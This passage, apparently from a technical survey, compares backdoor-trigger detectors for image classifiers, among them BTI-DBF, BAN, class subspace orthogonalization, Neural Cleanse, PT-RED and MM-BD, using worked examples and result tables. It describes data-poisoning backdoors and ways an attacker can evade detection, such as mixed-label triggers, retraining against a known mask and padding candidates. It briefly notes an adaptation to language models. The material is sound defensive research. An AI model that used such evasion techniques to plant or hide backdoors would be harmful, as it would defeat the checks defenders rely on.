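Collapse was common in practice. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained masks on backdoored ResNet18 networks for CIFAR-10 and added up each mask's entries. With BTI-DBF's objective, the sum was 8,054 for BadNets and 8,118 for Blend out of a possible 8,192, so the masks kept about 98% and 99% of the total weight.

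Their remedy adds a penalty λ|m| to the objective, where |m| is the size of the mask and λ sets its weight. The table lists their results with and without the penalty. The "kept" and "complement" columns show the cross-entropy for the correct label when the head receives only the features in that group.

| Attack | Mask size, no penalty | Complement, no penalty | Mask size, penalty | Kept, penalty | Complement, penalty |
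| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 8,054 | 2.17 | 2,259 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Blend | 8,118 | 2.22 | 2,085 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| WaNet | 7,703 | 2.39 | 7,401 | 0.06 | 2.34 |
| IAD | 7,895 | 2.25 | 7,899 | 0.03 | 2.25 |
| Bpp | 7,260 | 2.78 | 7,148 | 0.09 | 2.80 |

An even guess among ten classes has a cross-entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30. An almost empty complement should give about this value, and without the penalty, four of the five attacks do. Only Bpp is clearly above it, so its complement favours wrong classes, as the trigger features should. For WaNet and IAD, these averages don't show whether the features are misleading or have almost no effect.

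The penalty shrinks the masks for BadNets and Blend by almost three quarters but doesn't separate the trigger features from the natural ones. With a cross-entropy of 0.26, the BadNets complement typically gives the correct label a probability of about 77%. The classifier can still recognise dogs and trucks from the supposed trigger features almost as well as from the supposed natural features.

The same thing happens in the two-feature example with logit 2a + 2b when we add a penalty of λ times the sum of the mask's two entries. With λ = 0.4, the best mask is still (1, 1). With λ = 0.6, it is about (0.37, 0). The kept features then have a logit of 2.2 and the complement has 5.8, so the image is easier to classify from the complement than from the kept features. Both features are natural, but the mask puts all of one and most of the other in the suspicious part because the penalty for keeping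 them outweighs the benefit.

Xu and colleagues report an equally sudden change when they vary λ on a CIFAR-10 network. The mask's size is 7,898 at λ = 0.7, 597 at λ = 0.8 and 22 at λ = 0.9. At 0.8, the cross-entropy is 0.99 for the kept features and 0.23 for the complement. They recommend a value just above the point where the mask stops being almost full, and use 0.75 on CIFAR-10. This choice needs no knowledge of the backdoor, but a mask that is no longer full may still leave many natural features in the complement.

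The poisoning rate also affects the separation. For BadNets, Xu and colleagues measured a complement cross-entropy of 0.17 at a rate of 1%, 0.35 at 5%, 2.06 at 10% and 4.27 at 50%. The attack worked on more than 98% of images at every rate. So a backdoor can work almost every time even when its features have little influence on clean images, which leaves almost no signal for training a mask on those images. Most tests of these four methods with a stated poisoning rate use 5%. Yang and colleagues later tested UNICORN and BTI-DBF at lower rates.

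### Activating the trigger features with noise

Besides using a mask, BAN changes the network's weights so that clean images activate the trigger features. It multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its constant offset by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ are small numbers that may differ between neurons. BAN limits both to 0.3 on CIFAR-10, so a weight can change by up to 30%. It uses a 30-step search to find the values that make the network perform as badly as possible on the clean images.

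In a clean network, this noise should spread the errors over many classes. A backdoored network already has a strong connection from a few features to the target class, and the noise can easily cause errors by strengthening it. Many of the misclassified images should therefore end up in the target class.

The results of this search varied a lot between runs, so BAN combines it with the mask. It passes clean images through the altered network, multiplies their features by 1 − m, and checks whether the predictions concentrate on one class. In this test, a small four-layer network with a BadNets backdoor classified 3,607 of 5,000 images as the target class, compared with 419 for a network without one.

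The combination can work even when the mask separates the features badly. Suppose the noise raises the patch feature of a clean truck from 0 to 1, making its vector (0, 2, 1). The head still predicts "truck", by 4 to 3. If the mask gives the wheels a weight of only 0.5 and the patch a weight of 0, the complement keeps half of the wheel feature and all of the patch feature. Its vector is (0, 1, 1), and the head predicts "dog", by 3 to 2. This may be how BAN detects BadNets at a poisoning rate of 5%, where the complement alone is still enough to recognise the natural classes.

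However, such noise could strengthen the features of a class that the network recognises unusually easily, instead of activating a backdoor. Xu and colleagues report no false alarms on their clean networks, so this was not a problem in their tests.

### The four methods compared

Xu and colleagues ran all of the following tests themselves on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18. Each row covers 20 networks, and the BadNets and Blend attacks used a poisoning rate of 5%. The table gives the share of attacked networks that each method flagged and the share of clean networks that it correctly passed.

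| Networks | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF with the size penalty | BAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 90% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BadNets | 70% | 90% | 25% | 90% | 100% |
| Blend | 100% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| WaNet | 75% | 100% | 35% | 90% | 100% |
| IAD | 75% | 55% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Bpp | 60% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two columns for BTI-DBF support the collapse explanation. The original version fails on BadNets and Blend models, whose masks were nearly all ones, and succeeds on Bpp models, where the mask's complement clearly favours wrong classes. With the penalty, it flags nearly all of these models. The penalty evidently helps the generator even though it doesn't cleanly separate the features, perhaps because the generator can find the trigger only if it is free to change some features.

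BAN's average over three network architectures, including the clean networks, was 97.22%. The penalised version of BTI-DBF averaged 86.39%, UNICORN 78.61% and FeatureRE 72.5%. BAN also flagged all 40 networks with WaNet or IAD backdoors on TinyImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and raised no false alarms on 20 clean ones. Against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, it detected 18 of 20 networks.

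These figures are hard to reconcile with those in the earlier papers. For WaNet, the FeatureRE paper reports correct verdicts on 95% of ResNet18 networks. Using FeatureRE, Xu, Huang and colleagues found the right target in 18% of trials, and Xu, Liu and colleagues flagged 75% of networks. BTI-DBF scored 100% in the first test of WaNet and 35% in the second.

The disagreement comes partly from what each study measured. Xu, Huang and colleagues test only which class is the target in a network known to have a backdoor, while Xu, Liu and colleagues test whether a network has a backdoor at all. The studies also used different triggers and clean sets.

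Results also depend heavily on settings. Xu, Liu and colleagues loosened FeatureRE's default limits because they didn't work even for BadNets. With its default limits, UNICORN found a working trigger in every network, including the clean ones. After the researchers tightened those limits, it still raised false alarms on 6 of 20 clean ResNet18 networks. This is a serious weakness for a method with a fixed threshold, since the defender has no clean network on which to adjust the threshold. It also fits the earlier worry that a sufficiently flexible search can reach a class through its natural features.

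In both comparisons, the researchers' own method came out best. They presumably knew best how to set it up, so the ranking is less certain than it looks from the percentages. The measurements of mask size are better evidence, because they test the objective directly and don't depend on a threshold.

### Attacks on the mask

Xu and colleagues built an attack on BTI-DBF that assumes the attacker knows about the mask. They trained a network with a BadNets backdoor, computed the mask, and then continued training so that the complement also recognised clean images correctly. In the two-feature example, the extra training changes 2a − 2b into something closer to 2a + 2b, and the optimal mask should then be all ones.

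They didn't report how often BTI-DBF still identified the right target, but they tested two defences that build on it, one that retrains the network on the generated images and one that cleans incoming images. The first reduced the attack success rate from 99.98% to 0.78%, and the second to 5.32%. They think the attack failed because mixing the features is difficult and their defences repeat the search several times. The attack may also have failed because it used one fixed mask, while the defender computes a new one for the changed network. An attacker who updated the mask throughout training might do better.

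### One mask and ten classes

Sharing one mask between all classes creates a problem that a size penalty can't remove. If the backdoor's target class is dog, a slightly active patch feature pushes the network towards that label. This is wrong for a picture of a truck, so leaving the feature out improves the objective, but for a picture of a dog the label is correct and keeping the feature improves it. With ten equally common classes, the nine others will usually outweigh the target class, but the target's images still favour keeping the patch feature.

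Conversely, the shared mask may leave out a natural feature that has nothing to do with a backdoor if the feature helps one class a little and slightly misleads several others. For example, fur helps the network recognise dogs but may mislead it on a picture of a truck with a fur seat cover. A generator that is free to change this feature could then make many images look like dogs to a clean network. The original BTI-DBF flagged 3 of 10 clean networks on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, although nobody has shown that this was the cause.

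A defender who suspects the class "dog" needs to set aside the features that dogs naturally use, and a single mask for all classes doesn't identify them. Xu, Liu and colleagues note that a fixed mask doesn't always match the division between natural and trigger features, and leave a better separation to future work. Yang and colleagues' method, class subspace orthogonalization, learns a separate mask for each class.

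## Class subspace orthogonalization: a separate feature mask for each class

Class subspace orthogonalization, or CSO, adds a penalty to an existing detector's search. The penalty grows when a candidate has the features that the class under test naturally uses. Yang and colleagues posted the method online in December 2025, and it appeared in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. It works in four steps:

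1. Split the network at its last convolutional layer, so that h(x) is the output of that layer.
2. For each class, learn a soft mask from about ten clean images of that class.
3. Multiply the feature vector of each clean image by its class's mask.
4. Run the detector for each class, and penalise a candidate by the average cosine similarity between its features and the masked vectors of the class, counting negative similarities as zero.

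### Learning the masks

For class k, the mask mₖ minimises the sum, over the clean images x of that class, of

L(c(h(x) ⊙ mₖ), k) − L(c(h(x) ⊙ (1 − mₖ)), k)

where L is again the cross-entropy. This is BTI-DBF's objective, restricted to the images of one class.

In the dog-and-truck network, with logits of 2 × fur + 3 × patch for "dog" and 2 × wheels for "truck", the two clean dogs had the feature vectors (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 0). The best dog mask keeps the fur, which supports "dog", and leaves out the wheels, which support "truck". The objective is then −2.80, compared with −1.35 for a mask that keeps everything. The patch feature is zero in both pictures, so its mask entry has no effect.

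Now suppose the defender also has two clean trucks, (0, 2, 0) and (0, 3, 0), and learns one shared mask from all four pictures. Leaving out the wheels would still help with the second dog, but it would make both trucks unrecognisable. The best shared mask therefore keeps both fur and wheels. Its objective is −2.72, compared with −1.43 for fur alone. This mask is useless to a defender who suspects "dog", because it removes nothing from the dog pictures.

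In a real network the masks are much less certain. A ResNet18 needs 8,192 mask weights at this layer, and many different masks will fit ten images about equally well.

### The penalty

Let z be a candidate, which in the maximum-margin detector is an input image. Its penalty for class t is

Cₜ(z) = the average, over the clean images x of class t, of max(0, cos(h(z), mₜ ⊙ h(x)))

where cos is the cosine similarity. Taking the maximum with 0 is known as rectification. It means that a candidate gains nothing by pointing away from the class's features. In a follow-up from June 2026, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, cite the conference version and restate both formulas unchanged.

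With the dog mask (1, 0, 0), the two masked dogs are (2, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0). Suppose a candidate has the features (1, 2, 2), like a patched truck with a little fur, so its length is 3. Its inner product with the first masked dog is 2, so the cosine similarity is 2 / (3 × 2), or 0.33. The second gives 3 / (3 × 3), which is also 0.33, so the penalty is 0.33. With the shared mask, the second dog keeps its wheels and the similarity to it rises to 5 / (3 × 3.16), or 0.53. The candidate's wheels then raise the penalty to 0.43, although they do nothing to make the network output "dog".

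The detector looks for the z that minimises

−(margin of class t) + λCₜ(z)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Yang and colleagues use λ = 400 for the maximum-margin detector, which they chose so that the two terms would be roughly balanced. The detection statistic is still the margin alone. The penalty affects it only by changing which candidate the search ends up with.

In a small example, every feature ranges from 0 to 3 and λ is 10. Without the penalty, the highest margin for "dog" is 15, with fur and patch both at 3, and the highest for "truck" is 6, with wheels at 3. The table shows how the penalty affects these candidates and two alternatives.

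| Class under test | Candidate's features | Margin | Penalty | −margin + 10 × penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | Fur and patch, (3, 0, 3) | 15 | 0.71 | −7.9 |
| Dog | Patch alone, (0, 0, 3) | 9 | 0 | −9.0 |
| Truck | Wheels alone, (0, 3, 0) | 6 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Truck | Almost nothing, (0.01, 0, 0) | About 0 | 0 | About 0 |

For "dog", the target class, the patch alone now gives the lowest value, so the margin falls from 15 to 9. For "truck", the untouched class, an almost featureless candidate does better than one with wheels, so the margin falls from 6 to 0. As in the linear proof, only the trigger's contribution remains.

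This depends on λ. With λ = 5, the wheels candidate's value is −1, which is below 0, and the truck's margin stays at 6. The dog's margin stays at 15. A penalty that is too small relative to the natural margins may therefore have no effect, and a very distinctive class, the kind most likely to cause a false alarm, needs the largest λ.

### Why trigger features escape the penalty

The trigger feature is zero on clean dog images. Each entry of a masked vector is a feature's value on a clean image multiplied by its mask weight, so the trigger feature's entry is zero whatever its weight. Increasing that feature in a candidate therefore does not make the candidate more similar to a masked dog vector.

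This is important because the target class's mask may well keep the trigger features. Suppose the patch feature responds weakly to the second dog, whose vector becomes (3, 1, 0.1). The patch feature supports "dog", the correct class for this image, so keeping it improves the mask objective. The best dog mask is then (1, 0, 1), and the trigger feature counts as fully natural.

BTI-DBF would have trouble with such a mask because its generator must leave the kept features unchanged, so it couldn't use the patch. In CSO, the masked vector is (3, 0, 0.1), and a candidate with only the patch feature has a cosine similarity of 0.03 to it. The mask's error adds almost nothing to the candidate's penalty, because the penalty depends on both a feature's mask weight and how active the feature is on clean images of the class.

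CSO therefore relies on the trigger features being nearly inactive on clean images of the target class. Gu and colleagues found neurons that behaved this way in their traffic-sign networks. If an attacker made clean target-class images activate the trigger features strongly, the penalty would suppress those features too.

Natural features can be missed for the same reason. If none of the ten dog photographs shows a wet nose up close, the features that respond to one may be near zero in all ten masked vectors. The search can then use these features freely, even though they have nothing to do with a trigger.

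### A penalty in place of a projection

Unlike the exact projection in the linear proof, a penalty lets a candidate overlap with the class's features if the gain in margin is large enough. At λ = 400, the margin must rise by at least 4 to offset an increase of 0.01 in the average cosine similarity.

The penalty also differs from exact projection in how it treats the class subspace. Yang and colleagues define the class's intrinsic subspace as the span of its masked vectors, but their penalty uses only the directions of the individual vectors. In the earlier example with the clean samples (0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1), exact projection removed the trigger (0, 0, 1) completely. The penalty compares the trigger with each sample separately, which gives similarities of 0 and 0.71 and an average of 0.35, so the trigger is penalized but remains possible.

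Projection in general has trouble with triggers that coincide with natural features. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, 2026) studied backdoored reinforcement-learning programs for mobile phone networks. When the trigger coincided with the legitimate signal, a linear detector applied to what remained after projection did no better than chance, although a nonlinear classifier could still detect the trigger perfectly. CSO's penalty is less strict than a projection, but it also measures similarity by inner products, so there is no reason to think it avoids this problem entirely.

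Projection is clearly safer than the cosine penalty in one respect. A candidate can reduce the penalty by adding features that lower its cosine similarity to the class. If the dog-and-truck network had two more features that affected neither logit, a candidate for "truck" could set its wheels and both of these features to 3. Its margin would still be 6, but its cosine similarity to a clean truck would fall from 1 to 0.58. At λ = 10 its value would be −0.2, slightly better than the featureless candidate's 0, so the truck's margin would be back at 6. Exact projection would force the wheels to zero, whatever other features the candidate added.

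A network with 8,192 features gives the search many ways to do such padding, but the search can change features only through the image, so it may not be able to raise the irrelevant ones without affecting the others. A larger λ would also make padding harder. Yang and colleagues don't examine padding, so how much it matters in practice is unclear.

### Testing the mask and the rectification

Yang and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time. They used the maximum-margin detector with the penalty on ten clean and ten backdoored ResNet18 networks for CIFAR-10, five times each. The attack was one-to-one BadNets at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or a mixed-label version of it. In the mixed-label version, the attacker also puts the trigger on some images of other classes but leaves their labels correct, which teaches the network to react mainly when the trigger is on the source class.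 (An appendix describes some of the tests as all-to-one, but the figures for the standard design match the one-to-one results.)

The table gives detection accuracy, which for clean networks is the share correctly classified as clean. The first row is the maximum-margin detector without CSO.

| Design | Clean networks | BadNets | Mixed-label BadNets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 86% | 66% | 40% |
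| Standard CSO | 96% | 96% | 70% |
| One mask for all classes | 98% | 88% | 36% |
| No rectification | 96% | 70% | 32% |

Each percentage covers 50 trials but only ten networks, so one network accounts for 10 percentage points. The difference between 66% and 70% for BadNets could easily be chance. A drop from 70% to 36% is harder to attribute to chance, since it must involve several networks.

A shared mask keeps most of the benefit against ordinary BadNets but none against the mixed-label attack, where the detector does about as well with no penalty. One possible reason, as the dog-and-truck example suggests, is that a shared mask has to keep features that matter to any of the ten classes, so a candidate is penalized for using features that have little to do with the class under test. This may be enough to hide a weak trigger, but Yang and colleagues don't report measurements that would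 confirm it.

The 34-point gap also suggests that at least some of CSO's masks probably didn't collapse to nearly all ones, as BTI-DBF's did, even though CSO's mask objective has no size penalty to prevent this. If the shared mask and all the class masks had collapsed to ones, they would have been identical, and so would the penalties. Only the random starting points of the search would have differed, and they are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

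Class masks may resist collapse better than shared ones because each applies to only one class. For pictures of dogs, it helps to leave out every feature that indicates another class, but a shared mask has to keep many of those features because other classes' pictures depend on them. The gap doesn't establish that the class masks separate the features well, though, because it could also arise if the class masks had collapsed and a poor shared mask had made things worse.

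Even if the masks collapsed to all ones, the damage would be smaller than in BTI-DBF, because the masked vectors would be the clean images' feature vectors, which still differ from class to class. In the example, the furry patched truck's penalty would rise from 0.33 to 0.43, and the patch alone would still have a penalty of zero. Yang and colleagues don't report a test of CSO without masks, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the improvement comes from the masks and how much from comparing candidates with images of the right class.

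Removing the rectification had an even larger effect on BadNets, where accuracy fell to 70%, barely above that of the detector without a penalty. Without rectification, a negative cosine similarity lowers the objective, so the search is rewarded for moving away from the class's natural features even if this reduces the margin.

Suppose the features in the earlier example can also be negative. The patch candidate (0, 0, 3) has a margin of 9 and a value of −9. The candidate (−2, 0, 3), with negative fur, has a margin of only 5, but its similarity to a clean dog is −0.55. Without rectification, its value is −10.5, so the search chooses it over the patch candidate, and the target's statistic falls from 9 to 5 even though the backdoor is just as strong. With rectification, its value is −5, so the search keeps the patch candidate and the statistic stays at 9.

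The large effect of removing the rectification also shows that some features were negative. If all the features were nonnegative, every cosine similarity would be nonnegative too, and removing the rectification would change nothing. Negative features are consistent with the architecture of ResNet18, which sets negative values to zero only after the last convolution, so the convolution's direct output can have either sign.

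The earlier guarantee for linear classifiers with nonnegative features therefore doesn't apply to CSO at this layer. But negative values give trigger features a second way to avoid the penalty. If the patch feature is −1 on clean dogs and 3 when the patch is present, a patch candidate has a negative similarity to the clean dogs, and the rectification sets that similarity to zero.

Leaving out the rectification can sometimes help. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted the penalty to language models and used plain cosine similarities. In one model they examined closely, the true trigger moved the features slightly away from those of the target class. Without rectification, the penalty rewards movement in that direction, which can make such a trigger easier to find.

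### Split layer, penalty weight and number of clean images

The remaining design tests used the same attacks. The standard setting (last convolutional layer, λ = 400, ten images per class) again scored 96% on clean networks, 96% on BadNets and 70% on the mixed-label attack. Each row of the table changes one setting.

| Setting changed | Clean networks | BadNets | Mixed-label BadNets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
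| Split at the 9th convolutional layer | 88% | 74% | 56% |
| Split at the 11th | 90% | 78% | 58% |
| Split at the 13th | 96% | 88% | 64% |
| Split at the 15th | 98% | 90% | 64% |
| λ = 100 | 84% | 70% | 44% |
| λ = 200 | 90% | 90% | 66% |
| λ = 600 | 96% | 92% | 70% |
| λ = 800 | 90% | 96% | 68% |
| 1 clean image per class | 70% | 84% | 44% |
| 5 clean images | 92% | 96% | 68% |
| 50 clean images | 94% | 98% | 66% |
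| 100 clean images | 100% | 96% | 72% |

CSO works better at later layers. Early features tend to respond to edges and textures that many classes share, so the masked vectors from early layers are probably less specific to each class. Even at the 9th layer, the detector did somewhat better than without a penalty. This comparison covers only a small patch trigger. Splitting the network early reduced BTI-DBF's accuracy much more for WaNet than for BadNets, and the same could be true of CSO.

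The results for λ fit the small example. The penalty has almost no effect at λ = 100, and the exact value makes little difference between 200 and 800. A defender could therefore use half or double the best value and still benefit.

A different network may need a different λ. If all the logits were twice as large, the margins would double while the cosine similarities stayed the same, so λ would have to double too. A defender can set λ without knowing the trigger, by running the search and checking that neither term dominates. Yang and colleagues say they chose λ to balance the two terms, but don't give an exact rule.

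With only one clean image per class, CSO raised false alarms in 30% of trials on clean networks, about twice as many as the detector without a penalty. One image shows only some of the features the network uses to recognise a class, and the number will differ between classes. The penalty may then suppress most of one class's natural margin and little of another's, which would make the second class stand out. With five images per class, this problem mostly disappeared.

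Using more images didn't make detection worse with CSO, although it could with the linear classifier. CSO averages over the images, and the average becomes more stable as their number grows. A trigger feature that is inactive on clean dog images adds nothing to the similarity with any of them, whether there are ten or a hundred.

Yang and colleagues took the images from the unaltered part of the training set, so the network had already learned to classify them. A defender without the training data would have to use new images, on which the network may be less certain and the features less typical. In their June 2026 follow-up, they used 30 test images per class instead, but against a different kind of attack, in which the attacker mislabels a whole unknown class and uses no trigger. In those experiments, averaging the masked vectors of each class before computing the similarity raised the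 area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect detection, from 0.84 to 0.89. They suspect that comparing a candidate with every image separately penalises it too heavily, but they didn't report whether averaging also helps against ordinary backdoors.

### Mislabelled and altered clean images

Some images in a defender's clean set may be mislabelled. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of this by mislabelling part of the set and running the detector on the same two attacks. With 10% of the labels wrong, detection accuracy was 96% for BadNets and 72% for the mixed-label version. With 20% wrong, it was 90% and 68%, and with 30% wrong, it was 90% and 66%.

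A rough calculation shows why the loss is so small. Suppose three of the ten "dogs" are really other things, and their masked vectors have nothing in common with a dog's. A candidate made of dog features then has a similarity of about 1 with seven of the vectors and 0 with the other three, so its penalty falls from 1 to 0.7. This has the same effect as lowering λ from 400 to 280, which is still in the range where the penalty works well.

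An altered training image in the clean set could do more harm than an ordinary mislabelled one. A patched truck labelled "dog" has the features (0, 2, 2), and the dog mask would keep the patch and leave out the wheels. The masked vector (0, 0, 2) points in exactly the trigger's direction. If this is one of ten images, a patch candidate has a penalty of 0.1, which lowers its margin by 40 at λ = 400. Yang and colleagues didn't report this case, and the assumption that the defender collects the images independently is meant to exclude it.

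They also altered the clean images. With random colour changes, detection accuracy was 94% for BadNets and 70% for the mixed-label attack, and with blurring it was 96% and 74%. They conclude that the method is fully robust to both kinds of shift. But the altered images were still CIFAR-10 photographs, with the same subjects and framing. Pictures from another camera or source could differ from the training data in ways that colour changes and blurring don't imitate. The paper gives results for label errors and altered images only on backdoored networks, so it isn't known whether an imperfect clean set causes more false alarms on clean networks.

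## Four detectors with and without the orthogonality penalty

Those design tests all used the maximum-margin detector, MM-BD, against one small patch. Yang and colleagues also added the penalty to Neural Cleanse, to PT-RED and to a variant of MM-BD that maximises a single logit. They tested these detectors against a much wider range of attacks on three image sets. The penalty usually improved detection, sometimes raising it from almost no trials to most of them. But some attacks still went undetected in nearly every trial, and Neural Cleanse raised so many false alarms on one image set that its detections there mean little.

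### Neural Cleanse: the smallest patch

Neural Cleanse is the patch search whose formula FeatureRE moved from the pixels to the features. With a pixel mask m and a pattern p, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, minimise the following for class t over clean images x from the other classes:

L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p), t) + μ|m|

Here |m| is the sum of the mask's weights, each between 0 and 1. The search adjusts μ as it runs so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

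Neural Cleanse uses the mask size |m| as its detection statistic and treats small values as suspicious. Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 9, 42, 45, 47, 49, 51, 53, 55, 58 and 60. The median is 50, and the median distance from it is 5. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 7.4. It flags a class as a target if its mask size is more than 2 × 7.4 = 14.8 below the median. The smallest mask is 41 below the median, or 5.5 times 7.4, so Neural Cleanse flags that class and no other.

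The penalty adds λCₜ to the objective for each altered image, where Cₜ is the average rectified cosine similarity to the class's masked feature vectors. The statistic is still |m|. In MM-BD the penalty lowers the margins of untouched classes, but here it should make their patches larger. In a clean network, the smallest patch that turns trucks into dogs may be something like a dog's ear, which the penalty discourages because it activates dog features. The attacker's patch doesn't activate the target class's features, so that class's patch should stay small.

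### PT-RED: the smallest additive change

Xiang and colleagues' detector, PT-RED, tests every pair of source and target class separately. Starting from zero, it gradually builds an additive change v that raises the target class's probability on clean images of the source class. It stops once v makes the classifier assign a set share of those images, for example 80%, to the target class. Stopping early keeps v small without a separate term for its size.

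Ten classes make 90 ordered pairs. PT-RED takes 1 divided by the size of v as the statistic for each pair, so an unusually small change gives an unusually large value. A single target class can account for at most nine pairs, so PT-RED fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the 81 smallest values and corrects the fit for having left out the rest. If G(r) is the share of this distribution below the largest value r, then

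p = 1 − G(r)⁹⁰

is the probability that the largest of 90 ordinary values would be at least r. PT-RED reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05, so r has to lie in the top 0.06% of the fitted distribution.

PT-RED searches each pair of classes separately, which should help against one-to-one attacks. Neural Cleanse needs a patch that works on all the other classes, although the attacker may have trained the trigger on only one. But PT-RED has to run 90 searches instead of ten.

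With the penalty, the search minimises L(f(x + v), t) + λCₜ(x + v), summed over the clean images of the source class. The statistic again depends only on the size of v.

### MM-BD: the largest margin, or the largest logit

MM-BD starts from 30 images of random noise rather than existing images. It changes each noise image to raise the margin of the class under test and keeps the highest margin reached. It then fits a gamma distribution to all the classes' margins except the highest and computes a p-value much as PT-RED does.

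With ten classes, the fit uses only nine numbers. For a network to be flagged, its highest margin has to lie in roughly the top 0.6% of the distribution, and nine numbers give a poor estimate of that part of the curve. A threshold of 0.05 should give 5% false alarms, but Wang and colleagues measured 11.3% for MM-BD on CIFAR-10. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 reduced false alarms to 6.7%, but also reduced the share of backdoored networks detected from 91.3% to 85.3%.

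They attribute the large margins to overfitting. Natural features vary from picture to picture, while the poisoned images all repeat the same trigger, so training makes the network respond to it too strongly. This raises the target class's logit and lowers the others. In a network with a one-pixel backdoor for "deer", they searched for an input that maximised only the "deer" logit. The other logits were much lower than in a clean network, even though the search objective didn't include them.

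The maximum-logit variant uses only the target's logit for both the search and the statistic, so it loses the information in the other logits. Yang and colleagues tested it only with the penalty and only on CIFAR-10. It passed 96% of clean trials, the same as MM-BD with the penalty, but of the 19 attacks, it matched MM-BD on six and did worse on 13. The largest gap was on a mixed-label one-pixel attack, where it scored 46% and MM-BD scored 94%.

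Unlike the other detectors, the original MM-BD needs no clean images. Yang and colleagues came up with the penalty to let MM-BD use clean images when a defender has them, so the improved version doesn't work without them.

### Why λ is 0.01 in one detector and 400 in another

Yang and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for Neural Cleanse, 0.1 for PT-RED, and 400 for MM-BD and the maximum-logit variant. The penalty for a single image lies between 0 and 1, but the rest of the objective differs greatly in scale between detectors.

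Neural Cleanse and PT-RED use cross-entropy, which is close to zero once the change works. If the target's probability is 99%, the cross-entropy is 0.01. With λ = 0.01, raising the penalty from 0 to 1 adds as much to the loss as lowering the target's probability from 100% to 99%. With λ = 0.1, it adds as much as lowering the probability to about 90%.

A λ of 400 would ruin either search. An even guess among ten classes has a cross-entropy of only 2.3, and lowering the average cosine similarity by 0.006 would reduce the loss by as much, so the search would hardly move toward the target class. The margin in MM-BD, however, can keep growing long after the target class has the highest score, so a weight of 0.01 would have practically no effect there. The penalty is therefore not 40,000 times as strict in MM-BD, even though its weight is 40,000 times as large.

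### The networks and attacks

The tests used CIFAR-10, GTSRB and the first 40 classes of TinyImageNet. GTSRB has 39,209 training images of 43 types of German traffic sign. The TinyImageNet subset has 500 training images per class and is much harder to classify. Clean networks reached only 66% accuracy on it, compared with 95% on GTSRB.

As in the design tests, each figure covers 50 trials, five on each of ten networks. The attacked networks had random target classes. On an attacked network, a trial counts as correct only if the detector both flags the attack and identifies the target class. The versions with the penalty used ten clean images per class, except on CIFAR-10, where PT-RED used 100 with and without the penalty.

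Yang and colleagues aimed for the lowest poisoning rates that still gave a working attack, but some of the rates could probably have been lower. The one-to-one Bpp attack on CIFAR-10, for example, worked on every image at 1%. Most of these rates are still far below those in the papers that introduced the detectors. Wang and colleagues, for instance, poisoned 10% to 20% of the training images in their own tests of Neural Cleanse.

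On GTSRB and TinyImageNet, Yang and colleagues replaced the one-to-one attacks with attacks using seven source classes. They don't say why, but Wang and colleagues had found that a single GTSRB class has too few images for a successful attack.

The network architecture also varied with the attack. On CIFAR-10, most attacks used ResNet18, but WaNet, the input-aware attack (IAD) and Bpp used a related network, PreActResNet18. The clean CIFAR-10 networks all appear to have been ResNet18. If so, the results for those three attacks have no false-alarm rate from the same architecture.

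### The mixed-label attack

Yang and colleagues designed the mixed-label attack to stop a one-to-one trigger from redirecting classes the attacker did not mean to affect. The attack adds images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels.

The table compares ordinary and mixed-label attacks on CIFAR-10, with the ordinary version first. Each mixed-label attack used equal numbers of mislabelled and correctly labelled trigger images. "Unintended" is the share of images outside the source and target classes that the trigger redirected. The last two columns give detection accuracy.

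| One-to-one attack | Unintended | MM-BD | MM-BD with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 54% → 25% | 66% → 40% | 96% → 70% |
| Chessboard | 58% → 24% | 32% → 0% | 78% → 66% |
| One-pixel | 36% → 4% | 68% → 20% | 100% → 94% |
| Blend | 42% → 6% | 52% → 12% | 84% → 78% |

All four mixed-label attacks still worked on more than 90% of source-class images, and they lowered accuracy on clean images by only about one point. But they altered twice as many training images as the ordinary attacks.

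The lower detection rates make sense. In the dog-and-truck network, the patch always pushed the output towards "dog". If training also includes patched frogs labelled "frog", the patch alone becomes weaker evidence for "dog", and MM-BD gains less by producing it. Neural Cleanse also needs a patch that works on all the other classes, which the attack trains the network to prevent. Its accuracy on BadNets fell from 94% to 48%. PT-RED tests each source class separately and lost much less accuracy on the three triggers it can usually find. On the chessboard attack, for example, its accuracy fell only from 100% to 90%, and with the penalty it scored 100% on both versions.

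An attacker can make detection even harder by adding more trigger images with correct labels. With 0.1% of the training set mislabelled and another 0.3% carrying the trigger under correct labels, MM-BD with the penalty detected the BadNets attack in only 46% of trials. The attack still worked on 89% of source-class images.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives detection accuracy in per cent. Where an entry has two numbers, the left one is without the penalty and the right one is with it. The table leaves out all-to-one chessboard and one-pixel attacks because all three base detectors found every one of them without the penalty.

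| Networks | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | MM-BD | Maximum logit with penalty | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 72 → 70 | 62 → 72 | 86 → 96 | 96 | 52 | 0 |
| *All-to-one* | | | | | | |
| BadNets | 90 → 100 | 0 → 54 | 82 → 92 | 90 | 54 | 72 |
| WaNet | 26 → 54 | 46 → 62 | 90 → 88 | 84 | 56 | 34 |
| IAD | 44 → 74 | 4 → 12 | 76 → 84 | 66 | 34 | 32 |
| Label-consistent | 0 → 4 | 10 → 10 | 30 → 76 | 56 | 74 | 4 |
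| Bpp | 0 → 18 | 10 → 10 | 0 → 36 | 32 | 40 | 6 |
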